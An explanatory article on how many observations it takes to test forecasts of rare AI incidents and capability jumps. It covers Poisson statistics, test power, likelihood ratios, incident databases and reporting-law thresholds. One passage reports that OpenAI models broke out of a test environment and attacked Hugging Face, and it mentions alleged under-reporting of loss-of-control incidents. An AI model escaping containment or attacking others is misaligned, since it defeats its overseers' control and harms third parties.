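# How many observations it takes to test forecasts of rare AI incidents and capability jumps

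## What a test of rare events has to decide

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near-harm, though the exact definition depends on the catalogue. Incidents are plentiful when all levels of severity are counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025. Serious incidents are much rarer, as are capability jumps, which are gains in measured AI capability well above the previous trend. Anyone who forecasts either may wait years for a single event that bears on the forecast.

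Earthquake researchers have worked on the same problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, examined entries to an experiment that opened in Italy in August 2009 and scores written forecasts against future earthquakes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and leave open which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields will carry over.

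Suppose one forecaster expects one serious AI incident a decade and another expects two. A single incident in five years would barely favor the second forecaster, who expected exactly one in that time, over the first, who expected half an incident. The probability of exactly one incident is 30% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. The probability of at most one is 91% under the lower rate and 74% under the higher, so most plausible five-year records would be consistent with both forecasts.

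### The Poisson model

Those percentages come from the Poisson model, in which events occur independently at a given rate. The rate is the expected number of events per year, or per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened (runs, users, miles). Rate multiplied by the time or exposure observed gives the expected events, μ. The probability of seeing exactly k events is then

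P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1.

The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Cut the five years into n slices, each so thin that it has room for one incident at most, and give every slice the same small chance, μ/n. The chance that all of them stay empty is (1 − μ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−μ) as the slices get thinner. For k incidents there are roughly n^k/k! ways of choosing the slices that contain them. Each choice has probability (μ/n)^k, times e^(−μ) for the slices that stay empty. The n's cancel and the formula is what remains. For the two forecasters it gives:

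| Incidents in five years | Once a decade (μ = 0.5) | Twice a decade (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 1.9% |

This derivation relies on two assumptions. The first is that incidents are independent, so the derivation multiplies the slices together as if an incident in one had no effect on the next. A defective model running in thousands of products would break that assumption, because one defect could cause harm in many places in the same month. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such recurrences should count as one incident or many. When events cluster, the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows (overdispersion), and the percentages above imply too much certainty.

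The other assumption is that the rate is known, though it can change over time. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes on counting events, explains that the sum of independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count, so a forecaster who expects risk to climb can give a different rate for each year and add them up. The forecaster has to state the rates and their units, because AI use is growing fast enough that "0.2 a year" and "0.2 per billion users" will soon be very different forecasts. If the tester has to guess which one the forecaster meant, the rate is no longer known.

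A Poisson count with expected value μ typically differs from μ by about √μ, its standard deviation. For the two forecasters, that is 0.7 and 1.0 incidents, both larger than the 0.5 difference between their expected counts. If they had expected 100 and 200 incidents, the standard deviations would be 10 and about 14, far smaller than the difference of 100, so it would be easy to tell the forecasts apart from the count.

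### Null models, false alarms and power

A test needs a null model, which describes the data we would expect if nothing of interest were happening. Researchers partly choose what counts as "nothing of interest". For Italian earthquakes, Werner and colleagues describe a "model of least information" that spreads earthquakes evenly over the map, at the past average rate and with the usual mix of sizes. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) instead uses the benchmark that a new model must outperform. For the two forecasters, the null model here is a rate of once a decade, and the alternative, the hypothesis that the test is meant to detect, is twice a decade.

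Before looking at the data, the tester chooses the count at which to reject the null model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test rejects the null model when it is true. If the rule is to reject at two or more incidents in five years, that rate is 9%. Many fields by convention tolerate no more than 5%. Because counts are whole numbers, meeting that limit means raising the threshold to three incidents, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.4%. Power is the probability that a test detects a stated difference when it exists. Under the stricter rule, the power to detect a doubled rate is only 8%, so the test would miss it 92 times in 100.

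The test is even weaker if the higher forecast, two incidents a decade, is the null model. Only a shortage of incidents could then count against it, and the most extreme shortage, no incidents in five years, has a 37% chance under that forecast. No five-year result could therefore reject it in favour of the lower forecast at the 5% level.

The likelihood ratio needs no threshold. It measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For these two forecasters, the ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 2^k × e^(−0.5), where k is the number of incidents. No incidents gives 0.61, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. One incident gives 1.2 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, two give 2.4 and three give 4.9. Someone who initially found the forecasters equally credible should put the second one at 55% after the single incident in the story above.

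The McGill notes reprint a 1989 *Montreal Gazette* story reporting that children born near a nuclear power station on Lake Huron had leukaemia at 3.5 times the normal rate. The story was based on two cases, against 0.57 expected. At the normal rate, two or more cases would occur 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.4 to 12.7. That 11% is a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists first among common misinterpretations the reading that there is an 11% chance the normal rate was the true one. The calculation assumes the null model, so it cannot also give the probability that the model is true.

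It is a worse mistake to treat a failure to reject a model as good evidence for it. In the five-year test, the once-a-decade model is not rejected 98.6% of the time if it is true and 92% of the time if the real rate is double. A failure to reject therefore favours the model by a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, which is almost no evidence. For one incident in five years, the McGill tables give a 95% interval of 0.03 to 5.57 for the expected count, which is a rate of less than one incident a century to more than one a year. Both forecasters' rates fall well inside that interval, and so would much higher or lower ones.

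In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) thought that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem in medicine than significant results too small to matter. The misreading has persisted. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* cites surveys of five journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology, in which 38% to 63% of the sampled articles took a non-significant result to mean "no effect". The vocabulary is partly to blame. *Statistical significance and its critics* notes that Jerzy Neyman, who helped to found this style of testing, used "accept" merely as shorthand for "do not reject", but readers can easily take the word to mean more than that. A failure to reject can be evidence for the null model only when the test had high power, meaning that it would probably have detected a real difference, and the five-year test for a doubled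 rate plainly did not have high power.

### Four claims that need different tests

The claim that serious AI incidents are becoming a bigger problem could mean several things, and data that settle one meaning may be useless for another.

Testing a claim about the level of a rate, such as twice a decade, takes one observed count and one expected count. All the claims so far have been of this kind.

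Testing whether a rate has changed means comparing two observed counts, with no forecast to supply an expected number. Suppose a catalogue lists three serious incidents in one five-year period and six in the next. The standard method, which *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model* (2024) applies to patients joining a trial, treats the total of nine as fixed and calculates how it should divide between the periods. If exposure was equal and the rate did not change, each incident was equally likely to fall in either period, and six or more of the nine would fall in the second period 25% of the time, so chance could easily produce this apparent doubling. If exposure also doubled between the periods, an unchanged rate would put two thirds of the incidents in the second period, which matches the six out of nine observed.

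Adjusting for exposure can even reverse the direction of a trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for AI insurance, combines several data series into an index of frontier AI incidents and an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by roughly 100% a year and the usage index by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. The ratio still falls when any single series is left out, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The paper presents this as a sign that the systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use, and they may be. But the ratio would also fall if the catalogues recorded a shrinking share of incidents, and leaving out one series at a time does not rule that out.

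Severity needs its own test, because a forecaster can predict the yearly number of incidents exactly and still be badly wrong about how severe they will be. Werner and colleagues tested twelve earthquake forecasts for Italy separately on number, location and magnitude. The magnitude test rejected none of the twelve on 57 years of data with 83 earthquakes. On 106 years of data with 183 earthquakes it rejected four, mainly because they gave the largest earthquakes too low a probability and three above magnitude 7 had occurred. Werner and colleagues advise caution about those four rejections because the records from before 1950 are less certain. They attribute the uninformative results to the forecasts themselves, whose predicted magnitudes were too similar for the test to distinguish.

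Finally, someone may want to know only which of two forecasters is better. For this, seismologists use the information gain per earthquake. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) defines the gain for each earthquake as the logarithm of the ratio between the two forecast rates where it struck, minus the difference between the total numbers of earthquakes they forecast divided by the number that occurred. The sum of these gains is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A test then checks whether the average gain differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The best way to do this is still under discussion. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) recommends that CSEP, the international programme behind the Italian experiment, move from its current T-test to the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters'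 average scores.

A forecast can beat its rival and still have the wrong rate. Suppose one forecaster expects one serious incident a decade and another expects two. If five occurred in five years, the likelihood ratio would favour the twice-a-decade forecaster by 19 to 1. But at that forecaster's own rate, five or more incidents would occur in fewer than 1 in 250 five-year periods, so the forecast would fail a test of its rate.

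### Events and disagreement

When each forecaster gives a constant rate, the likelihood ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower, raised to the power of the number of events, then divided by e raised to the difference in expected events. In the running example, each incident doubles the odds in favour of the higher forecast, and each year lowers them by about a tenth because the higher forecaster expected 0.1 more incidents per year. Time therefore affects the ratio only through the number of events observed and the difference in the number expected.

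Over the same five years, the test's power depends heavily on how far the true rate is from the null model's. With a null model of one incident a decade and a threshold of three incidents, the power is 8% if the true rate is double that of the null model, 19% if it is triple and 88% if it is ten times as high. Power also rises with the number of events expected. A worked example in the McGill notes also tests for a tripled rate, but with 4.5 events expected under the null model instead of 0.5, and the power is 87%. The notes advise planners to set the size of a study in events rather than years or people, because "ultimately the precision is governed by the number of events."

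Adding uneventful observations is a poor substitute for observing more rare events. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, simulated tests of whether a measured feature is associated with a rare outcome. When they held the number of rare cases at 100 and raised the total sample from 200 to 2,000, statistical power levelled off well below 100%, whereas it quickly approached 100% when cases made up half of every sample. Their setting differs slightly from that of the two forecasters, for whom a year without events does provide a little evidence. But adding millions of harmless AI runs to a catalogue will do little to distinguish between two explanations of the few that went wrong.

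The extreme case comes from the Italian experiment, where a single earthquake was enough to make one forecast fail a test. The forecast had given zero probability to any earthquake above magnitude 6.25 in one cell of western Sicily, and the Belice earthquake of January 1968 struck there at magnitude 6.39. On a different test, the same 57 years of data were not enough to fault any forecast's overall mix of magnitudes.

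## Turning a forecast into a count that can be tested

The calculations so far assumed that the count was known. That is reasonable for earthquakes, because seismometers record when and where each one struck and how large it was. But people decide what to call an AI incident, whether to report it, and where one ends and the next begins. Those decisions can change a count by far more than chance does, so nobody can test the forecast "one serious AI incident a decade" as it stands.

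### What to settle before the data arrive

The forecaster and the tester should agree on six things, in this order, and write them down before the observation period begins:

1. Choose the catalogue whose definition of an AI incident will apply, and decide whether a fault that recurs in many places counts once or every time.
2. Set the severity threshold, such as more than 50 deaths.
3. Say which date counts: the day the incident happened or the day someone disclosed it.
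4. Fix the observation window, and a later day for taking the count, so that slow reports have time to arrive.
5. If the rate is per user, run or mile, name the measure of exposure and who publishes it.
6. Write down the rival rates in the same units.

The two forecasters who expect one and two serious incidents a decade could ask how many incidents between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 that killed more than 50 people will be listed in the AI Incident Database on 31 December 2032. Both could then look up the count. They would set their rates last, because the rates depend on every other part of the question. If the threshold dropped to a single death, both would need much higher rates.

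How long to wait after the forecast window closes before counting depends on the kind of incident. In the data behind *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the average reporting delay for autonomous-vehicle incidents was 170 days. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% were recorded within four months. A count taken on the last day of the window would be nearly complete for deepfakes but could miss many vehicle incidents. Counting incidents by disclosure date removes the wait, but a batch of old cases disclosed in one month would then look like a surge in new incidents.

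### One question about chatbots, seven answers

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template called SORT for wording the question. Its four parts are the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question becomes "among these subjects that have this opportunity, how many risk events occur per period?" The analyst still has to choose the date rule and the rival rates.

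Their worked example is about chatbots and self-harm. The subjects are conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the comparison is between 2024 and 2025.

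That is a precise question, and the answer still depends enormously on what the analyst counts:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries about one individual | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Harms attributed to all matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
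| Harms in the OECD monitor without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations on the subject | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The huge range in the third row comes mainly from two of the twelve entries. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to match entries to the question and to give each a low and a high estimate of the number of harms, then added up the estimates. Six of the 2025 entries described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were "composite narratives", general stories about a pattern of harm. The two entries that produced the huge range were composite narratives, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither listed cases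 that could be counted, so the model's estimates for them had to be very wide.

For the last two rows, Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate on usage figures instead of the databases. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all US chatbot users, estimating that there were about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published tests of its own models, they estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then multiplied each month's conversations by that month's rate of undesirable responses, which gave the totals of 2.4 million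 for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

So harmful conversations rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half. This result is less certain than it looks. The estimate uses the same 0.15% for both years, so exposure tripled only because the number of users grew. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's scores on conversations it had chosen as challenging, which the estimate applies to every other company's chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation, which used rough guesses for the uncertainty, gave 59% weight to more use with less harm per use, 10% to a rise in both, and 32% to no clear classification.

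### What a raw count mixes together

Three quantities multiply to give the number in a database:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

A raw count gives only the product of the three factors, so a change in any of them can change the count. If the recorded share stays constant, it cancels out of the ratio between two years' counts, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. Any change in the share changes that ratio by the same factor.

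In the chatbot case, estimated harm rose 1.7-fold while individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose threefold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the share of harms recorded in the database grew by a factor of 1.8, but there were only eight individual cases over the two years. If the recorded share had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 37% chance of six or more of the eight cases falling in 2025.

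The two main public databases also record different shares of incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident. Differing definitions don't explain the gap, because the AI Incident Database counts alleged harm and near-harm in one list, which should make its total the larger one.

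Collection methods explain more of the difference between the two databases' counts. The OECD monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news weeks after a death can appear as a second incident. It also includes many composite narratives. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions that human editors check, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. Its editors sometimes put a whole cluster of events into one entry. Because the OECD monitor tends to count an event more than once and the AI Incident Database depends on what a small group of volunteers happens to read, a forecast has to be scored on the same database throughout.

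### A public count against a mandatory one

Researchers can check a public count of self-driving car incidents against mandatory reports, because California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

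The study then used the same rules to sort each month of both series into one of six phases, which range from no evidenced occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance was achieved, so it is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, where zero means no agreement beyond chance.

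Some of that mismatch was inevitable because the database had no vehicle incidents in 54% of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. Agreement could therefore not have exceeded 46%. The comparison also seems to mix different populations. The database's vehicle incidents include Tesla crashes under human supervision and events outside California, which the study removes only in a later step that examines what a human expert could infer. (It also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates span 74.) The low kappa is good evidence against using the raw public series in place of the official one, but weaker evidence about what a carefully matched public series could do.

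The official figures include miles driven, so incident counts can be adjusted for exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The study attributes the incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. But the P value for the fall was 0.27, so the data are also consistent with a constant rate per mile.

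Deepfakes have no official count and no direct measure of exposure like miles driven. The study instead measured exposure by the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of older interest every 24 months. It used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. An algorithm that detects abrupt shifts in a series then found one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Over the next 43 months, the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline, and the study calls the change irreversible.

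That conclusion depends on the penalty the algorithm applies to each change point. A higher penalty yields fewer change points. Penalties from 3 to 7.5 gave the March 2022 result, while penalties from 1 to 2.5 instead gave breaks in October 2021, January 2023 and February 2025. After the February 2025 break, the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average, even though the database was recording 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest number in the series. Deepfake incidents clearly became more common, but whether and when they did so relative to the available tools depends on the penalty and on GitHub stars.

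### Reporting laws and their thresholds

Compulsory reporting might eventually give AI researchers something like California's collision file, but each law sets its own threshold for what must be reported. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses, which the AI Incident Database would accept.

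California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

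A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

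The choice of threshold can determine whether an incident is counted. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI Incident Database lists the attack as Incident 1604, but a count based on California's law would leave it out. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and one of its deputy directors, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

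The wording of the law may explain why. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this was a data breach with no reported casualties. The deception category requires a material increase in catastrophic risk rather than injury, and it excludes some behaviour during evaluations. Lawyers can argue about whether a hacking test is an evaluation "designed to elicit" an escape. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any existing reporting law. Two forecasters who had bet on "a reportable incident in 2026" would have to agree on how to read the law before they could settle the bet.

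A new reporting duty can also produce a false break in a series. Suppose ten serious incidents happen every year and the public learns of three, until a new law raises that number to nine. The count triples while the rate stays the same, and a change-point algorithm will place the break close to the law's start date. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, illustrates how large this effect could be. It alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation.

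Start dates and thresholds also change. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the state lowers its threshold, the same series will have a second artificial break. A tester can treat each of these dates as a known break, or choose a window that does not cross one.

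Official counts may be hard to obtain. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the incident reports they hold. For now, public forecasts have to rely mainly on databases built from news reports.

### Testing a forecast of rapid growth

Entrants in an AI forecasting hackathon fitted a Poisson regression to yearly totals from the AI Incident Database and projected that incidents would rise six- to elevenfold within five years. Over five years, that range is equivalent to compound growth of 43% to 62% a year.

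The forecast's starting point is ambiguous, which a written baseline would have prevented. The forecast measures the rise from 215 incidents, which it calls the 2025 level, but its table gives 215 as the total for 2024 and projects 302 for 2025. Its range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, a four- to eightfold rise from 302, or 33% to 53% a year.

The database's quarterly lists of additions allow an early check. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. The next quarter brought 109, and the quarter from May to July 2026 brought 148. The first and last of these quarters are half a year apart, so squaring the ratio between them gives the growth over a full year:

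| Incidents counted | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | May–July 2026 | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All additions | 108 | 148 | 1.37 | 88% |
| All additions except those about Kosovo | 108 | 133 | 1.23 | 52% |
| Additions that happened in the same quarter | 62 | 56 | 0.90 | −18% |

The first row has considerable counting noise. If additions followed a Poisson model, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 1.07 to 1.76, which is growth of 14% to 208% a year. That interval excludes zero growth and includes every rate the hackathon entrants forecast. The total of 256 incidents is too small to distinguish 43% growth from 62%, because the expected count in each quarter differs by only about four incidents between the two rates, and the standard deviation of that count is eight.

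The other two rows show a larger problem. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through the country's local news. Fifteen of the 148 additions came from Kosovo. Removing them cuts the apparent growth from 88% a year to 52%, which is in the middle of the forecast range. In the previous quarter, Atherton had also run concentrated searches of news sources elsewhere in the Balkans for incidents the database had missed.

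The growth becomes a decline when we count only incidents that happened in the same quarter they entered the database. Switching from the first row to the third changes the ratio by a factor of 1.5, while counting noise in the first row can change it by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. The decline is also unreliable, because late reports keep arriving. By the end of July 2026, the database had added at least 27 more incidents that happened between November and January, which raised that quarter's count from 62 to at least 89. The May to July quarter had not yet had the same six months for late reports to arrive.

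More data will reduce the counting noise. If the database records between 1,250 and 2,500 incidents in 2030, as the entrants forecast, chance will typically move the yearly total by only 2% or 3%. But a few editors' decisions about where to search could still move it by 10%, as happened with Kosovo in a single quarter. A fair test of the forecast would require counting incidents by the date they happened, with the same delay between the end of each period and its count. Incidents found through special searches would have to be counted separately, unless those searches covered every period equally.

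## How many events a rate test needs, and how many years that takes

Once two forecasters agree on what to count, they can work out before collecting any data how long a test of their forecasts needs to run. In the running example, one expects a serious AI incident once a decade and the other twice a decade, and a five-year test had only 8% power to detect the higher rate. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would take about 90 years in this example.

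### A test of fixed length

Let μ0 be the number of incidents expected over the whole test if the null model is true, and μ1 the number expected if the higher rate is true. The test is one-sided, so only an unusually high count rejects the null model.

A count with mean μ has a standard deviation of √μ, so the count varies by different amounts under the two forecasts, which makes them awkward to compare. Taking the square root of the count removes most of this difference. When the count is near μ, adding one to it adds about 1/(2√μ) to its square root, so a standard deviation of √μ in the count becomes about √μ × 1/(2√μ) = 1/2 in the square root, whatever μ is. Doubling the square root makes the standard deviation about 1 under both forecasts.

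The rest follows from the normal curve:

1. If the null model is true, twice the square root of the count varies around 2√μ0. It goes more than 1.645 above that value only 5% of the time, so the cutoff is 2√μ0 + 1.645.
2. If the higher rate is true, it varies around 2√μ1, and it stays above 2√μ1 − 0.842 in 80% of cases.
3. For the test to have 80% power, the second value must be at least as high as the cutoff. This gives 2(√μ1 − √μ0) ≥ 2.49.

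Each expected count is a yearly rate, λ, multiplied by the number of years, T. Substituting these gives

T ≥ 1.55 / (√λ1 − √λ0)²

For rates of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, the answer is 90 years.

The formula is an approximation, but it is easy to check by adding up Poisson probabilities. Over 90 years, the null model expects 9 incidents. It gives 14 or more a probability of 7.4%, which is over the limit, and 15 or more a probability of 4.1%, so the cutoff is 15. At the doubled rate 18 incidents are expected, and 15 or more would occur 79.2% of the time. That falls just short of 80%, and the test reaches it in the 91st year. The table repeats the exercise for other true rates, always against a null model of 0.1 a year:

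| True rate | Square-root formula | Exact calculation | Incidents expected under the null model | Incidents needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 306 years | 301 years | 30.1 | 40 |
| 2 times | 90 years | 91 years | 9.1 | 15 |
| 3 times | 29 years | 30 years | 3.0 | 7 |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 0.3 | 2 |

Detecting a rate 1.5 times as high takes about 100 times as long as detecting one ten times as high. The last two columns apply to events of any frequency. If the null rate were ten a year instead of one a decade, the test for a doubled rate would still need about nine expected events but would take only eleven months.

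Breslow and Day, in *Design Considerations*, a chapter on planning studies of cancer and other diseases, use the same formula and find it inadequate only for very small studies looking for large effects. The bottom row of the table describes such a study. With 0.3 incidents expected, the count is nearly always 0 or 1, so its distribution is far from normal. The average square root of the count is 0.28, about half the 0.55 that the formula assumes.

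A longer test can have less power than a shorter one, because the cutoff has to be a whole number of incidents. In three years, two incidents are enough to reject a rate of once a decade, and a tenfold rate would produce at least two 80% of the time. After four years, two incidents are no longer enough, because the null model would produce two or more 6% of the time. The test then needs three, and power falls to 76%. This also happens with larger counts. In Breslow and Day's tables, a study with 10 events expected under the null model has 80% power to detect a rate 1.92 times as high, while a study with 11 expected events needs the rate to be 1.95 times as high.

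A study's claimed power can be wrong even when it expects plenty of events. An exercise in the McGill University notes is based on a study of cancer downwind from sour gas refineries in Alberta. The planners expected about 102 cancers at the normal rate and claimed more than 90% power to detect a rate 1.2 times as high. The exact cutoff for 102 expected cancers is 120. A rate 1.2 times as high would produce 122 on average, so the study had about a 60% chance of reaching its cutoff. According to Breslow and Day, 90% power with 100 expected cancers requires a rate 1.32 times as high.

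The 90-year figure also depends on the test's power and on which forecast is the null model. Raising the power to 95% extends the test to about 158 years, while accepting 50% shortens it to 39. The exact calculation gives 97 years if the twice-a-decade forecast is the null model and the test looks for fewer incidents than it predicts. All these figures assume that incidents are independent, and the test would take longer if they cluster.

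### How quickly evidence builds up

A fixed-length test gives one verdict on one date. A tester can instead follow the likelihood ratio as it changes from year to year. After T years and k incidents, its logarithm is

k ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)T

If the higher rate is true, k will average λ1T. Dividing by T gives the average growth in evidence per year:

λ1 ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

If events occur at a rate of 0.2 a year and the rival forecast is 0.1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio favoring the true rate grows on average by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.1, or 0.0386, a year. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.00, which takes about 78 years to reach at that average rate.

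If the null model is true, k averages λ0T, and the natural log of the likelihood ratio in favor of the null model grows on average by (λ1 − λ0) − λ0 ln(λ1/λ0) = 0.0307 a year. At that rate, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 after 98 years.

Evidence builds up slowly because each incident doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, but the wait between incidents lowers them. If the true rate is two a decade, the average wait is five years, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5), or 0.61. An incident and the wait for it together therefore multiply the odds by only 1.21. If the true rate is one a decade, the average wait is ten years, and an incident and its wait multiply the odds by 0.74, which favours the lower rate.

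This growth rate is an example of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that the average log likelihood ratio converges to this value over many independent observations. A cleverer way of scoring the same yearly counts would help little. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares the likelihood ratio with a broad class of running measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null model is true, and none of them grows faster in the long run.

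Seismologists also measure evidence per unit of time. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) describes the "mean information gain per unit time" that Vere-Jones introduced in 1998 to compare an earthquake forecast with a reference model. The largest possible gain over a constant-rate Poisson model measures how predictable the earthquakes are. If AI incidents followed a constant-rate Poisson model, that maximum would be zero, because no forecast could do better than one that used the correct rate.

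Both waits, 78 and 98 years, assume that one of the forecasters is exactly right. For when neither is, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* also gives the average growth of the log likelihood ratio as λ ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0) a year, where λ is the true rate. In the running example, this growth is zero if the true rate is 0.144 incidents a year, so the evidence would not tend to favour either forecaster however long the tester waited. At 0.15 a year, it would favour the higher forecast, but at the average growth rate the likelihood ratio would take about 750 years to reach 20 to 1. At 0.5 a year it would take only 12 years, although the higher forecast would still be far too low.

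The 78-year figure is based on an average, so the evidence may still fall short by then. At the higher rate, the expected count after 78 years is 15.5 incidents, but it takes 16 to bring the likelihood ratio to 20, and the chance of at least that many is 48%. In *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021) distinguish growth, which is the expected value of the logarithm of the evidence, from power at a fixed sample size, which is the probability that the logarithm passes a threshold. To have an 80% chance of a ratio of at least 20 on a date chosen in advance, the forecasters would have to wait about 156 years.

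That is much longer than the 90-year test, even though both have 80% power, because the 90-year test requires less evidence. Its cutoff is 15 incidents, and 15 incidents in 90 years give a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The result would be significant at the 5% level, but someone who started at even odds should still give the null model a 20% probability. The stricter threshold also keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% even if the tester checks the ratio every year and stops early.

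### What a quiet period can rule out

The tests so far have relied on incidents happening, but the calculation is much simpler if none do. At a rate of λ incidents a year, the Poisson probability of no incidents in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is 3.00. T years without an incident therefore exclude any rate above 3/T at the 5% level, which is known as the rule of three. Excluding a rate of one incident a decade takes 30 years without an incident, and excluding a rate of one a century takes 300.

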